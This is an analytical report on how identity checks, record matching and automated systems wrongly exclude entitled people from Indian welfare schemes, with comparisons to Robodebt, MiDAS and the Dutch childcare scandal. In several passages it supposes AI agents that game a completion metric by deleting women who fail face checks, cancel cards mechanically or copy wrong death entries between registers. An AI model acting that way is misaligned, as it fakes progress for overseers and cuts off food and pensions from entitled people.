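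Suppose a state government's system sends UIDAI a woman's fingerprint, and UIDAI answers "No". UIDAI does not know whether she was eligible for any scheme or how much she was due. If a successful check follows an hour later, UIDAI cannot tell whether she got her ration or went on to the bank. It also has no record of what the dealer did after the failed check. He may have found her name in a paper register and given her the grain anyway.

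UIDAI can evidently sort identity checks by the kind of organisation requesting them, because it gave the Supreme Court separate results for government services. It could therefore publish failed attempts for each of the 492 organisations that its dashboard lists as user agencies. These figures would help identify faulty scanners and poor connections. But a single state agency may run checks for several schemes, and the rates would still count attempts rather than people.

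The department that runs the scheme is much better placed to measure this, because it knows which households are entitled to grain and which of them collected any, and it has its own log of checks. If it joined these records every month, it could list each household that was due a ration but has no recorded collection, and separate those that tried and failed from those that never tried. The ministry says it resolves complaints about failed checks together with the department concerned, but complaints are a poor substitute for such a list. Someone who cannot get a one-time code because her husband has the phone may also find it hard to complain.

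The joined records would still not show the reasons, so someone would have to ask the households. A household that made no attempt may have moved away, not needed the grain that month, found the shop closed, or given up.

### The Jharkhand experiment

Jharkhand began to require a biometric check at its ration shops in 2016. Muralidharan and colleagues arranged for the state to introduce it in a random order across 132 sub-districts, which represented 15.1 million people. They then followed a panel of 3,840 beneficiaries through household surveys and compared areas that already had the requirement with areas still waiting for it.

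Random order matters because rations fail for many reasons, including late grain, cheating dealers and flooded roads. The check would have looked harmless if the state had started with its best-connected towns, while starting with the most corrupt districts would have made it seem to cause problems that were due to corruption. With a random order, the areas should be alike on average, so a difference between areas with and without the check that is too large for chance can be attributed to the check.

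The check alone raised beneficiaries' cost of collecting the ration, including wasted trips and lost time, by 17%, and the share who received nothing by 2.4 percentage points. Much of the harm fell on households with no Aadhaar number linked to their ration record, and the value of what they received fell by about a tenth. Leakage did not fall, which is consistent with the fact that a fingerprint check does not stop a dealer from giving customers less than he records.

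If 2.4% of the 15.1 million people lost their ration in a given month, about 360,000 people would be affected. This figure is rough because the 2.4% estimate is for households and has a margin of error. A loss of this size would be easy to miss on a dashboard showing that more than nine in ten households collected their grain.

Leakage did fall sharply after the state began to use the machines' records for reconciliation, but so did the benefits that people received. Officials worked out how much grain each dealer should still have in stock and reduced his next delivery by that amount. A dealer whose records show 500 kg in stock may have sold it on the market months ago. When the state sends him 500 kg less, he cannot give his customers grain that he no longer has, and he may cut their rations before his own profit. The evidence for the effects of reconciliation is weaker than for the check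 itself, because reconciliation did not begin in a random order and the researchers had to rely more on comparisons over time.

The total of 1.5 to 2 million covers all legitimate beneficiaries who lost access at some point during the reforms, though they were not all without grain at the same time. This partly explains why it is so much larger than the monthly estimate for the check alone.

Muralidharan and his colleagues attribute most of the harm to decisions about how the state managed the transition, and less to the technology itself. It isn't hard to imagine a gentler version. The state could have linked every household's number before making the check compulsory. It could have written off dealers' old shortages and started counting afresh, so that customers did not pay for grain that had disappeared the year before. (These are illustrations, and nobody tested them in the experiment.)

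A defender of biometric checks can fairly conclude that a better-run reform would have kept much of the gain and done less harm. A critic can reply that beneficiaries are affected by the reform as it is actually run, and that officials under pressure to save money will often hurry. Both seem right, but the critic's point probably matters more when an AI agent makes the changes. Jharkhand had to install machines shop by shop, which took months and left time for complaints to arrive. An agent with the right permissions could apply a new reconciliation rule to every dealer in the state overnight.

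The effects of AI agents today may differ in size from those measured in Jharkhand. Nearly all ration beneficiaries now have a linked number, so the group that suffered most there, people without one, has shrunk. The experiment also tested fingerprint machines with fixed rules, and an agent that looked for an explanation before refusing anyone might do better. No comparable experiment has yet tested this.

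### Face checks for mothers and small children

Face checks need only an ordinary phone and can help people whose fingerprints have worn away. According to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, almost 60% of the digital certificates that pensioners used to prove they were alive in November 2025 involved a face check. In July 2025, Himachal Pradesh became the first state to bring face checks to its ration shops (Tyagi, 2026, *AI in Welfare Systems*).

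The largest welfare scheme to make face checks compulsory provides take-home rations, which are packets of food for pregnant women, new mothers and small children. Women collect these from anganwadis, the village centres that also provide preschool and health checks. The Ministry of Women and Child Development began a pilot in August 2024, introduced optional face checks nationwide that December, and made them compulsory from 1 July 2025, according to News Nation's *Face capturing, e-KYC completed for 75.12 per cent of eligible beneficiaries*.

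An anganwadi worker first registers each woman through e-KYC in an app called Poshan Tracker, using a one-time code and a live photograph. When the woman later comes for food, the worker photographs her again and the system compares the faces. A woman can fail these checks because she does not have the phone that receives the code, her Aadhaar photograph is old, or the network is down.

The ministry has released several completion rates, which do not all measure the same thing:

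| Date | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 75.12% | Beneficiaries who had completed e-KYC and face capture |
| December 2025 | 91.38% | Beneficiaries who had completed the paperwork |
| December 2025 | 52.68% | Beneficiaries who had received a ration through a face check |
| June 2026 | 97.87% | Active beneficiaries who had completed e-KYC and face matching |

The rise from 52.68% to 97.87% is weak evidence of improvement because it is mostly a comparison of collecting food with completing a registration. The December figures are also inconsistent. Deccan Herald reported them as 45.1 million and 27.9 million people out of 47.3 million, which would be 95% and 59%.

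*AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (Rizwan, 2026) describes the remaining half of the beneficiaries in December as "locked out", but the figure doesn't establish that. Some may have received food without a face check, and others may have had no food to collect. Rizwan found centres in Jharkhand that had received no supplies for two months, where women still had to come in for a scan to stay on the list.

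Her individual cases are stronger evidence. A 26-year-old mother in Jharkhand lost her rations ten weeks after giving birth because her face no longer matched a photograph taken when she was 18. The code that might have helped went to her husband's phone in Delhi. A woman in Bihar, nine months pregnant and anaemic, had gone without rations for four months. She had travelled to the block office twice to update her photograph, and both times staff told her the server was down.

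These women were entitled to the food, and nobody disputed who they were. Their cases prove that identity checks turn away entitled people, but not how often. Rizwan estimates that more than a million women would go without the food if one centre in ten had as many failures as one she visited in Bihar. But the one-in-ten figure is an assumption, and the Bihar centre may not be typical, because journalists tend to visit centres where they have heard of trouble.

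By June 2026, 932,322 of 43.7 million active beneficiaries remained unmatched, according to South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026). Two members of parliament had asked how many people received their food late or not at all because of the checks. The ministry answered with the completion rate, which doesn't measure this, because some unmatched beneficiaries may have received their packets by another route and some matched ones may have received nothing because the centre had run out.

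Another reason to distrust the 97.87% is that supervisors press anganwadi workers to show 100% completion, according to workers who spoke to Rizwan. The workers said they are told to remove women who repeatedly fail, three or four at each centre, and to enrol others who can pass. If four of a centre's 50 women always fail, its completion rate is 92%. Deleting those four raises the rate to 100% without feeding anyone who wasn't fed before. An AI agent told to raise the completion rate might find the same method without a supervisor suggesting it.

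This makes the variation between states hard to interpret. Karnataka reported 99.94%, Kerala 90.91% and Arunachal Pradesh 74.99%. Mountains and weak networks may well explain Arunachal Pradesh's figure, but they are a less convincing explanation for Kerala's. Workers in Kerala may have left more of the unmatched women on the list, in which case its lower figure would reflect better treatment of those women.

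The checks also take up workers' time. For *How I Investigated the Use of Facial Recognition in India's Flagship*, Rizwan (2026) surveyed 163 anganwadi workers through an online questionnaire that unions shared on WhatsApp. Three-quarters reported frequent network failures. An attempt took over three minutes, and the checks added more than three hours to the working day. Over 80% wanted the system scrapped. Rizwan says the sample is not representative, and workers with a grievance were probably more likely to answer. The survey is decent evidence of what goes wrong, but it can't reliably show how common the problems are.

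A researcher who took the app apart for Rizwan found that it uses Google's ML Kit to detect that a face is in the picture. Google says that ML Kit cannot recognise individuals. A separate system, which the government has not named, matches the faces. An auditor would need that system's error rate on pregnant women and on photographs that are years old. The ministry has not disclosed whether anyone tested it on pregnant women before the launch. *Automating Exclusion* (Kishwar and Goyal, 2026) calls for the government to publish refusal rates. These would be useful as long as the count still includes the women whom workers have deleted.

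### What it costs to pass

Someone who collects her grain on the third trip counts as a success in every rate described so far. Mudliar calls what she spent to get it a private cost, and traces such costs in rural Rajasthan to four recurring problems.

A check that eventually succeeds is logged as a success, even if it caused hardship. When the connection or the server fails, people wait at the shop or come back another day, and day labourers lose wages either way. Some children miss a day of school to authenticate in place of adults whose fingerprints are worn. Mudliar obtained official data for rural Rajasthan showing that children from households below the poverty line were overrepresented among those who authenticate for rations, compared with children from better-off households.

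People who use one-time codes must also pay for a handset and phone credit, and visit an enrolment centre whenever their number changes. Mismatched records can be the most tiring problem. Someone whose name is misspelt may have to visit several offices, each requiring a document from another. Mudliar found that people were rejected repeatedly before their records matched.

An agent could reduce some of these burdens, for example by telling people that the server is down before they set out. It could also add to them by asking for one more document, which takes the agent almost no effort but may cost the person who has to fetch it a day's pay. Anyone measuring an agent's performance should therefore record trips, hours and money as well as refusals. Mudliar suggests that governments measure how quickly people complete a check, which would capture at least part of this burden.

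### Taking a baseline before an agent arrives

To tell whether an agent helps or harms, a state needs these figures from before it introduces the agent. It should draw the sample from the benefit register as it stood some months earlier, because the current list leaves out people whom officials have since removed, and those removed lost the most.

The measure should also include people who never entered the digital system. According to The News Minute, a 2023 study found that about 3.6% of Adivasis (members of India's indigenous communities) in one district of Andhra Pradesh had no Aadhaar card. Failure rates leave these people out, even if they are entitled to benefits, because they cannot take the check without a card.

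Interviewers would ask each household what it was due last month, who went to collect it, how many attempts and trips that took, and how much it received. The state could then compare the answers with its own log. If the log shows 25 kg but the family remembers receiving 20, the dealer is probably at fault. If the family remembers three rejections and the log is empty, the machine may have been offline or the dealer may not have recorded the visit.

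Sample size matters because even a low rate can mean many people. If 3% of 1,000 randomly chosen households went without, the true rate is probably between 2% and 4%, and the range widens if interviewers visit many households in the same few villages. Two such surveys, one before the agent is introduced and one after, could easily miss a rise of one percentage point, which is about eight million people across India's ration scheme. A state can learn more from the same budget by interviewing extra manual labourers, older people and households with past failures, then weighting the results to match the whole register. It can also copy Jharkhand and introduce the agent in different areas in a random order, so that the effects of a late monsoon or a grain shortage aren't mistaken for the agent's.

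## Checking the records and matches an agent would act on

Many people lose a benefit because an office compared two registers, found that they disagreed and took a name off the list. Unlike a failed fingerprint scan, this doesn't happen in front of anyone. An agent that renews or cancels claims would work mainly from such comparisons, so it matters why the registers disagree and what the office does about it.

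### How a mismatch becomes a cancellation

When two registers hold the same Aadhaar number, a computer can use it to match their records. Vehicle, land and electricity records may have only a name and an address, typed by clerks who spell the same name in different ways. Software then has to estimate which records belong to the same person, a task called entity resolution. Amnesty International (2024) explains the method in its account of Samagra Vedika, the system that the southern state of Telangana uses to check welfare claimants.

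The state had more than 380 million records to build it from. Checking every record against every other would take about 72 quadrillion comparisons, so software of this kind first cleans the data and discards pairs that cannot match. It then scores how similar the two records in each remaining pair are, usually with a machine-learning model, and groups the records that seem to describe the same person. Someone has to choose the score above which two records count as a match.

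Suppose the software gives up to 50 points for a matching name, 30 for an address and 20 for a date of birth. (This scoring is invented, since the real formula is secret.) A rickshaw puller called Syed Ali and a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali live in the same part of Hyderabad. Their names score 40 points and their addresses 25, but the vehicle record has no date of birth. If the software ignores the missing date, the pair scores 65 out of 80, or 81%. It would then wrongly treat the rickshaw puller as the car's owner if the threshold were 80%, but not if it were 85%. If the software counts the missing date as zero, the pair scores 65% and isn't matched at either threshold.

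Linking people into households increases the risk that a false match will affect them. In Telangana a family cannot have a food card if any member owns a four-wheeled vehicle, has a regular job or runs a business. If five relatives are each checked against three registers, and each of the 15 checks has an independent 1% chance of a false match, the family has about a 14% chance of at least one.

Nobody has lost anything yet. The software then applies the scheme's rule, flags the family as ineligible and adds it to a list. An official with 20,000 flagged cards cannot visit every home by the end of the month. The office may or may not send notices before it cancels every card whose holder has not proved the flag wrong.

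Delhi cancelled 179,825 cards covering 745,107 people in this way in July 2026, according to The Pioneer's *Delhi govt cancels 1.79 lakh ration cards for violating eligibility criteria* (2026). In about 144,000 of the households, tax data showed at least one member earning over 600,000 rupees a year, five times the family limit at the time. Delhi raised the limit to 250,000 rupees the same month, but these families would still be above it if the match is right. An auditor would want to know whether the department matched them to tax records by number or by name. The other roughly 35,000 cards had gone unused for a year, which is weaker evidence of ineligibility because repeated fingerprint failures can also leave a card unused.

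Hindustan Times reported that in the national drive against "inactive" cards, the three months for e-KYC begin only after the card has stopped working. A family that passes the check in the second month has still missed a month's grain.

### How many of the flags would be wrong

How far an office can trust such a list depends on the detector's accuracy and on how rare its target is. For example, a register might hold 100 million records, 1% of them ineligible. If the detector flags 95% of the ineligible records (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 98% of the entitled ones (its specificity), a vendor could fairly call it 98% accurate.

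| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Entitled | 1,980,000 | 97,020,000 | 99,000,000 |
| Total | 2,930,000 | 97,070,000 | 100,000,000 |

About two-thirds of the 2.93 million flagged people are entitled to the benefit, so if the office removed everyone flagged, it would remove about two entitled people for every ineligible one. For only one in ten flagged people to be entitled, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.9%.

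The share of flags that are wrong falls sharply when more people are ineligible. If 30% were ineligible, fewer than 5% of the same detector's flags would be wrong. PRS cites older estimates that put inclusion errors in the ration system at around 30%, so flags may be more reliable when a state is looking for families above an income limit than when it is looking for invented people.

Each clean-up also leaves fewer ineligible records, so a larger share of the people flagged by the next one will be entitled. Once the office has cancelled all 2.93 million flagged records, only 50,000 ineligible records remain among 97 million. A new detector with the same error rates would flag about two million people, nearly 98% of them entitled. An agent that searched every month with a new combination of registers could reach that point within a year.

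But an agent could also make fewer false reports by looking for more evidence first. Suppose it runs a second check, just as accurate as the first, on everyone flagged. If the two checks' errors are independent, entitled people make up only about 4% of those who fail both. If the second check relies on the same faulty vehicle record, it will repeat the first check's mistakes, and the official will receive a list that is still two-thirds wrong but now looks doubly confirmed. Whether an agent would have caught the errors in the cases below therefore depends largely on whether it could have obtained evidence from another source.

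### Missing Aadhaar links in Jharkhand

Sometimes a record counts as a mismatch only because a field is empty. In March 2017 Jharkhand's chief secretary, the state's most senior civil servant, announced that ration cards without a linked Aadhaar number would become void in early April. By September the state had reported cancelling more than 1.1 million "bogus" cards.

Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in the state's Simdega district, died on 28 September 2017. Officials had cancelled her family's card because it had no Aadhaar link, and the family had gone without its ration for months. Her mother, Koili Devi, said the girl died hungry, asking for rice. The state government attributed the death to malaria, but activists from the Right to Food Campaign rejected that explanation. There was no post-mortem to settle the question. Both accounts could be partly true, since a starving child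 is less likely to survive an infection. The dispute over the cause of death does not change the fact that officials cancelled the card.

UIDAI's chief executive said at the time that the family had held Aadhaar numbers since 2013. If that is right, they had done what the state asked and nobody had recorded it. An agent assigned to complete missing links could have listed them for a home visit, but one assigned to enforce the April deadline would have cancelled the card, probably sooner than the officials did.

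Policy Circle says, without giving a source, that 30 million ration cards across India were lost to seeding failures. The figure is probably an allegation rather than a count, taken from Koili Devi's petition to the Supreme Court, where her lawyer used the same number in 2021 and the central government contested it. It is possible, but it would be about half of all the cards that states removed for any reason between 2013 and 2024.

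Better evidence on whether Jharkhand's cancelled cards were fake comes from data that Muralidharan and his colleagues collected on cancellations in the ten districts of their experiment. The economists Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi used those data in 2020 to argue that close to nine in ten of the cancelled cards belonged to real households. Muralidharan and his colleagues had focused more on the biometric check and reconciliation. A statewide cancellation drive would have reached areas both with and without the check, so we can learn little about the drive by comparing them.

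Much of the disagreement is about what "genuine" means. An interviewer who finds a family at its address has shown that the family exists, but it may still have held a second card or exceeded the income limit. The share of cancellations that were wrong must therefore be lower than nine in ten, perhaps much lower. But the state had called the cards bogus, and the survey is strong evidence against that narrower claim.

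### Samagra Vedika in Telangana

Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera, followed the case of Bismillah Bee, a widow who peels garlic for a living and shares a three-room house with 12 relatives. Telangana cancelled her family's food card in 2016 because its Samagra Vedika system had matched her husband, Syed Ali, to a car owned by another man, Syed Hyder Ali. The state refused to renew the card in 2021 for the same reason, while Syed Ali was dying of cancer.

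A local charity helped her find the car's registration number and, from that, its real owner. An agent that could read the vehicle register could have done the same in seconds. But it could not have solved her next problem, which was that the officials accepted the match was wrong and then refused her because of her income. The journalists found that her income was within the limit.

Officials in Telangana must supply reasons and evidence to overrule the system, but not to agree with it. It would likewise be easier for them to accept an agent's report that someone "owns a car" than to overrule it. They might pause more often if the agent had to report instead that two men with similar names live in the same area and that it could not compare their dates of birth.

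Samagra Vedika uses machine learning to link records, then applies the scheme's written conditions to decide who is ineligible. Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards and turned down 142,086 new applications without notice. The state only began using the software in the food scheme in 2016, as a pilot, so it cannot have caused all of these decisions.

S Q Masood, an activist in Hyderabad, challenged the cancellations in court. He told The Siasat Daily that if another man had his name and lived in his locality, the software would treat them as one person. The state's High Court dismissed his case, but in April 2022 the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to check in the field every card it had cancelled under central directives of 2016 (*S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana*, 2022). In his petition, Masood put the number of these cards at 1.9 million and complained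 that no cardholder had received a hearing. The judges also told the chief secretary to state on affidavit what field checks, if any, were done before the cancellations. Deccan Herald reported from the hearing that the state had used 17 parameters to choose which cards to cancel.

By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for re-verification and processed 205,734. It approved 15,471 of those it processed, or 7.5%. The state had earlier said that it tagged a house or vehicle to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases and had corrected most of those errors.

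The journalists conclude that officials had wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards, but the true rate could be higher or lower. Only about a quarter of the affected households had applied, and those with the best cases may have been the most likely to apply. Other families with good cases may have moved away or never heard about the review. Visiting the homes of a random sample of a few thousand households with cancelled cards would have given a far better estimate than half a million applications.

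Outsiders have not been able to test the matching. The state refused to release the source code, saying that the supplier, Posidex Technologies, had rights over it. Amnesty International spent a year trying to test EntityMatch, the commercial product on which the state's system is built, by feeding it made-up records and studying the results, but gave up because access cost too much. Amnesty also points to an incentive to set the threshold low, because a state that has paid for such a system needs to find enough fraud to justify the price. Telangana's presentation to the World Bank starts with savings and mentions false accusations only much later.

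Samagra Vedika had linked another woman, Maher Bee, to a car, though her husband has a paralysed leg and cannot drive. In November 2023 the Telangana High Court found that she was eligible for a ration card as soon as the state issued new ones. Two months later the state invited applications and used the same system to screen them, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). Unless someone had corrected the match by then, the state could have refused her again for the same reason.

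### Living pensioners in Haryana's family register

Haryana, in northern India, gives every family an eight-digit number called the Parivar Pehchan Patra (PPP, or family identity card). The state links it to records of births, deaths, land, tax and electricity use, and has required it for all welfare schemes since 2020. In 2022 a man named Dhuli Chand lost his pension because the register listed him as dead. Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024) reports that his relatives went to the district offices about ten times. That September, six months after the pension stopped, Chand, then 102, put on wedding clothes and rode to meet officials in a chariot, with a band and a placard announcing that he was alive. The procession worked, and he lived until October 2026, when he died aged 106, according to Punjab Kesari's *Haryana Dulichand Death* (2026).

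Over three years Haryana stopped the pensions of 277,115 elderly people and 52,479 widows after recording them as dead. Most of those records may well be correct, since many pensioners die every year, but the journalists estimated that thousands were wrong. The state did not tell them whether clerks or software had caused the errors, and Chand never received an explanation of his case.

Other pensions stopped because of recorded income or age. The state's figures on these are unusually revealing:

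| What Haryana stopped | Number | Later restored or found eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions of all kinds, 2022 to 18 February 2023 | 104,655 | 67,614 (65%) |
| Old-age pensions, as the chief minister reported in August 2023 | 63,353 | 44,050 (70%) |
| Subsidised ration cards, December 2022 | 960,235 | 130,068 (14%) by early 2023 |

The first row comes from the chief minister's reply in the state assembly, published as *Survey of Eligible Families* (Haryana Assembly, 2023). If every pension that stayed stopped was rightly stopped, the register was right about 35% of the time, which is close to the worked example above. The ration card figures come from another reply in the same session, also in the Assembly's records. In that reply, the chief minister said the state had withheld pensions from "only" 21,034 people. The two numbers may cover different periods or reasons, but a legislator who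 had only the smaller one would have thought the problem was a fifth as large.

More than a third of the stopped pensions were in one district, Yamunanagar, where officials restored 34,347 out of 37,988. This looks like a single bad batch, although the reply does not explain it. Officials restored half of the stopped pensions in the rest of the state. The ration card figure covers only families who asked for re-verification, so it probably understates the errors. In July 2026 Haryana decided to send inspectors door to door to recheck about 400,000 cancelled cards, Punjab Kesari reported.

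The chief minister told the assembly that the pensions had stopped because of information that beneficiaries had provided themselves. That is hard to reconcile with the case of Daya Kor, a widow whose pension ended because the register listed her and her nine-year-old granddaughter as having incomes of 600,000 rupees each. The state also draws on tax returns, public payrolls and crop sales, and estimates income from electricity use. When it relies on local knowledge, five committee members, one of them a student, each guess the family's income, and "logic-based artificial intelligence" determines the final figure. That phrase suggests fixed rules, but a senior official has also said the register uses machine learning. The government has not published the method, so nobody outside it can tell which is true.

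The same register has also helped people. Between July 2022 and March 2023, Haryana used it to find 39,175 people who had become entitled to an old-age pension and granted it without an application, according to the Haryana Assembly (2023). The state asked each of them for consent first. It did not check with people like Chand before stopping their payments, and they learned only afterwards that they had been recorded as dead. An agent could easily contact people in both groups before acting.

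Errors of this kind have continued. Surjan Singh, an 80-year-old in the city of Faridabad, went to his bank in mid-2026 after his savings ran out and found that no pension had arrived for about 18 months. His pension record gave his date of death as 26 March 2025. The news site Khabar Fast (2026) reported that the family register still listed him as alive and that officials did not tell him which document the death entry was based on. He spent three months visiting offices, and by then his complaint had gone to the state capital.

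An agent comparing the two registers would have seen the conflict on the day it arose. If it had been told to make the registers agree, it might have marked Singh dead in the second one too. A better rule would let a death entry stop a payment only if the entry carries a death certificate number and someone has tried to reach the family. Singh wanted much the same thing when he asked which document his entry was based on.

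Corrections also spread between databases less reliably than errors do. Ram Chander and his wife, Ompati, both 60, lost their pensions in March 2022 because the family register listed them as dead. By July the register showed them as alive, but another database did not, and each office said the mistake was elsewhere. The Tribune described a widower in Fatehabad district whose pension stopped after his wife's death. An official blamed Aadhaar details that nobody had updated in the family register. The Tribune also found that Bala Devi, in another village, swore two affidavits that she was alive and still did not get her pension back.

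Meanwhile, Haryana has been adding reasons to check people, according to a series of reports in Punjab Kesari. In June 2026 it began verifying 354,000 people whom the register lists as living alone, presumably because a family can lower its recorded income by splitting up on paper. The same month it gave pensioners 30 days to verify their date of birth or lose their payments, then relaxed the document requirements less than two weeks later. In September it cancelled another 13,265 ration cards, citing higher incomes and large electricity bills. A large bill may mean that a household is prosperous, or that three generations share one meter. If an agent ran all these checks at once, a widow living alone with no birth certificate could fail several in the same week, even though nothing in her life had changed.

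Other states are building similar registers. Amnesty International lists Tamil Nadu, Karnataka, and Jammu and Kashmir. Delhi authorised Aadhaar authentication for its own "Unified Data Platform" in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi govt notifies Aadhaar authentication for Unified Data Platform* (2026).

### Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme issued hundreds of thousands of false or unproven debts without using AI. From 2015, the government compared the income that benefit claimants had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax office records. If the figures seemed inconsistent and the person did not supply payslips, the system divided the annual income by 26 and used the result as their income for every fortnight.

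A student might earn A$26,000 in six months of work and then claim benefits for six months with no income. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden income while on benefits. Her tax and benefit records are both correct. The error comes from comparing a yearly average with fortnightly income, so cleaner data would not have prevented it.

In November 2019 the government conceded in Deanna Amato's Federal Court case that a debt calculated this way was not valid. By then it had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in such debts from about 433,000 people. It refunded or cancelled the debts, paid A$112 million in a class action settlement that the court approved in 2021, and agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million. The royal commission into the scheme called it "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report.

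Before Robodebt, staff often asked employers for the missing payslips. An agent could do that cheaply, and might notice that averaging income makes no sense for people in casual work. But officials went ahead with averaging even though government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that the law did not allow it, so they might also have ignored an agent that raised the same objection.

Michigan's unemployment agency also used fixed rules. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided fraud cases automatically between October 2013 and August 2015. It compared employers' records with people's claims, in some cases after spreading a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did. When it found a difference, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped using when they found work. If the person didn't answer within about ten days,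 the system recorded fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, plus interest.

When the agency later reviewed about 22,000 of the fully automated decisions, it reversed 93% of them. It reversed 44% of the cases in which an employee had played some part, so human involvement helped but still left an unacceptably high error rate. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could sue the state for damages for violating their right to due process, and the state settled for $20 million.

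A good agent would perhaps have made the most difference in this case. It could have seen that nobody had opened the message, then telephoned, written a letter or asked the new employer for an address. But if all of that failed and not replying still counted as fraud, the agent would only have produced a longer record of contact attempts to show a judge.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a machine-learning model that the tax authority used from 2013 to score applications. The model had learned from earlier claims which ones were likely to contain errors, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores but could not see what had produced those scores. People could also come under suspicion without the model, because officials pursued whole childminding agencies and treated all of their customers as suspects.

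A rigid reading of the law ruined families. If a parent had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs, or could not produce one document, the Dutch tax authority reclaimed the entire year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, accepted this reading for years, until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry described an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. In 2021, the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The state has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims.

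Many of these parents never learned which document was missing. An agent acting for them could have helped them ask, and one acting for the state could have told them at the outset. But an agent trained on the authority's past decisions would also have learned whom officials tended to suspect. Removing the nationality field might not have been enough to prevent this, because names and addresses carry much of the same information.

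### The proposal to use voter ID

On 30 October 2026 Rajiv Ranjan Singh, India's minister for village councils, said that beneficiaries would need a biometric check and the number on their voter card to receive payments, instead of Aadhaar (Choubey, 2026, *Voter ID cards, not Aadhaar, to access Panchayati Raj benefits now*). He complained that local centres could make an Aadhaar card for anyone within five minutes. A week later he said that the voter number would be required in addition to Aadhaar and would not replace it (Prokerala, 2026, *Rahul Gandhi, Rajiv Ranjan Singh engage in war of words*).

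The immediate effect may be small. His ministry runs no scheme that pays money directly into individuals' bank accounts, according to Business Today's *'Aadhaar card will no longer be the basis'* (2026), and by mid-November the government had issued no formal order. But the idea could spread to pensions and rations, as opposition leader Rahul Gandhi says he fears.

The main objection concerns the Special Intensive Revision, a nationwide rewriting of the voter rolls that has removed about 130 million names. Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026) argues that many of those removed are Muslims, women and poor people, and that they could now lose their benefits as well as their vote. The 130 million also include people who have died, moved or appeared on the roll twice, so the total is a poor guide to how many people would wrongly lose benefits. But if just 1%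 were living people entitled to a benefit, that would be 1.3 million people.

The minister has reason to criticize Aadhaar. UIDAI has been slow to cancel the numbers of people who have died, and in 2015 it had issued more numbers in Delhi than there were adults. But a voter roll covers only adult citizens, each in a single constituency, while Aadhaar covers residents of any age. The roll is therefore poorly suited to managing a child's ration or a migrant worker's pension. E. A. S. Sarma, a former senior finance official, also argues that dropping Aadhaar in this way would break the Aadhaar Act.

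*Civil society group urges Centre to delink welfare benefits from voter roll* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the Citizens for Fraternity Forum, a group of retired officials and public figures, asked the minister on 12 November to promise that welfare will never depend on a person's place on the voter roll. Whether such a promise holds will depend partly on what the software looks up. If it uses the voter number only to tell apart two people with the same name, a woman who has dropped off the roll can still receive her pension. If it checks the current roll every month, her pension stops once she is removed, perhaps because she was at work when the enumerator called. If an agent reads the reason for her removal and it is wrongly recorded as "deceased", the agent may copy that error into the pension register, and getting back on the voter roll would not restore her payments.

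## Applying what courts and statutes require

A pension office that lets an AI agent suspend payments is using a power that a statute gave it only under certain conditions. No court appears to have ruled yet on an agent that ended a welfare benefit, so anyone judging a proposal to use one has to reason from cases about fingerprints, databases and computer-generated letters. Foreign rulings don't bind Indian officials, but they show which objections have persuaded judges.

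### The 2018 Aadhaar judgment

India's Supreme Court upheld the Aadhaar Act by four votes to one on 26 September 2018, while striking down some of its provisions, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of Aadhaar Act*. K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired High Court judge, had argued among other things that welfare entitlements are themselves fundamental rights, so the state cannot withhold them because someone fails to produce a number. Section 7 of the Act lets a government do roughly what he objected to, by making Aadhaar authentication, or proof of having an Aadhaar number, a condition of receiving a publicly funded benefit.

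Justice A. K. Sikri, writing for three of the five judges, upheld Section 7. He found that stopping leakage was a legitimate aim, that checking identity served it, and that no less restrictive measure would work as well. In his passage on exclusion, reproduced by The Wire, he noted that UIDAI had claimed a biometric accuracy of 99.76% and that the petitioners had argued on the same basis. He reasoned that scrapping Aadhaar would hurt 99.76% of beneficiaries because of a 0.232% failure rate that officials could remedy. A project that reached hundreds of millions of people, he wrote, "cannot be crucified on the unproven plea of exclusion of some".

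This comparison assumes that people whose fingerprints match would lose their benefits without Aadhaar, although many had collected grain with paper cards for years. A better one would have weighed the people who gain from reduced theft against those the fingerprint checks turn away. In the Jharkhand experiment, whose results came out after the judgment, the checks alone did not reduce leakage.

Still, Sikri wrote for the majority that no entitled person should lose a benefit because age, injury or illness had changed their fingerprints, or because an iris scan failed. He suggested that the regulations should provide other ways to establish identity, and he wanted officials to find out why authentication had failed in each case. He upheld the project partly because the government seemed sincere about preventing exclusion. An official who cites the judgment to defend an agent therefore needs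 to show a working fallback as well as a low error rate.

In his dissent in the Supreme Court of India's *Justice K S Puttaswamy (Retd) versus Union of India*, Justice D. Y. Chandrachud warned that "efficiencies can compromise dignity" and that tying welfare to data could entrench existing inequalities. He held that a person's rights cannot depend on algorithms or probabilities. Even if a system works for 99.76% of people, each person it fails still has a right to a ration.

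Chandrachud's principle is more workable if read to mean that a low error rate does not remove the duty owed to a person the system fails. Read literally, it would rule out paper registers too, since clerks sometimes lose files. On the first reading, he and Sikri disagreed mainly about whether to trust the government's promise of a fallback. The dissent has no legal force in India, and in January 2021 the court refused to review the judgment, with Chandrachud dissenting again.

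### The accuracy figures before the court

The 99.76% was one of several figures that UIDAI gave the judges, and the others were much worse.

| Failure rate | What it measured | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
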